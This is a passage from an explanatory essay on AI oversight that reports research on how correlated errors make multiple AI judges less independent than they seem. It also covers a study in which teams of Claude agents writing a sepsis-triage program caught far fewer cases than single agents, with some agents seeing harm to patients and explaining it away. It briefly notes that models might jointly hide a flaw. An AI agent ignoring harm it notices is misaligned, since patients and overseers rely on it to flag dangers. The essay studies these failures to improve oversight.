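At a correlation of 0.39, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of questions, and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time when they agreed. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

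The three frontier models in the table come from three companies, so a count of organisations in the style of L2BEAT would score them as three parties. Each was wrong on roughly 8% of the main test. If their errors were independent, two of them would both be wrong on 0.08² = 0.64% of questions. With a correlation of 0.56, the figure is

0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 4.8%.

If either of two such judges can block a release, adding the second reduces the rate of missed problems from 8% to 4.8%. The rate would fall to 0.64% if the judges missed problems independently.

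Models' errors agree even more closely on other kinds of question. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The usual figure among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. On rough numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.59 between different small models, so combining 30 of them is equivalent to combining 1.65 independent models.

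Mixing strong and weak judges increases independence, as the last row of the table shows, but doesn't always improve accuracy. The mixed panel of eleven was right on 91.5% of the main test, while the three frontier models alone were right on 93.3%. On a second test, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number measures information and does not predict how often a majority will be right.

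Agreement between models can still be strong evidence that an answer is correct, but how strong depends on the questions. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families all agreed on 85% of the problems in a mathematics test, and 99.5% of those answers were correct. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, unanimous answers were correct only 77% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that agreement on its own safety questions will be as reliable as it was on the mathematics test.

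The sensible precaution is to run the judges on cases with known answers and count how often they all miss the same one. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set of examples for this. Such a test covers ordinary mistakes but cannot reveal whether two models would both hide a flaw in a program, since these studies measured wrong answers, not sabotage. Shared training data or methods could plausibly cause either kind of failure, so highly correlated errors on ordinary questions are at least a reason to doubt that the models are separate parties.

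### Agents that check less in teams

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that when AI agents divide a task between them, they often don't look for dangers. Such a team appears to have 1-of-N protection because any member might notice a danger, but unlike judges, the members don't have the job of checking.

The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving more lives and limiting costs.

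With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from tests of the single model, or from the same team's behaviour on another task.

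Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Another Claude model read the records of each run and noted whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents saw the harm but explained it away or treated it as somebody else's job. Across the five models, the single agent's advantage averaged 24 points. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced it to 4 points, so they account for 84% of the advantage. The evidence was weaker for the news task, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

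In Felten's terms, these coders could have done the right thing but did not take the trouble. Sagan's worry about guards who rely on one another seems to apply to software too, although the agents are easier to excuse because each was told to complete one module and developers train models to stay within their instructions.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Reviews by colleagues or the manager did not consistently close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system did not consistently close it either. A group chat helped somewhat with the two newest models on the sepsis task.

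The best results came from combining two measures. The manager wrote a safety document for the whole team, and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught rose by 26 points over the ordinary team with the lead alone, 15 with the document alone, and 32 with both. The document seems to have made agents' individual decisions more cautious, though it did not make them test more. The combination also worked on the news task, except with Opus 4.6, where the team still fell 8 points short of the single agent. In a third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead had a similar effect with Opus 4.1.

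Appointing a lead moves the team from nominal 1-of-N protection towards 1-of-1, which is normally a step down on the scale. Here it was an improvement, because one agent that checks the work protects the team better than eight that could check it but don't. However, a faulty lead can now change every file. The lead also ran on the same model as the coders, so it would probably miss whatever that model tends to miss. A lead running on another company's model might catch more, but Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and never mixed two in one team.
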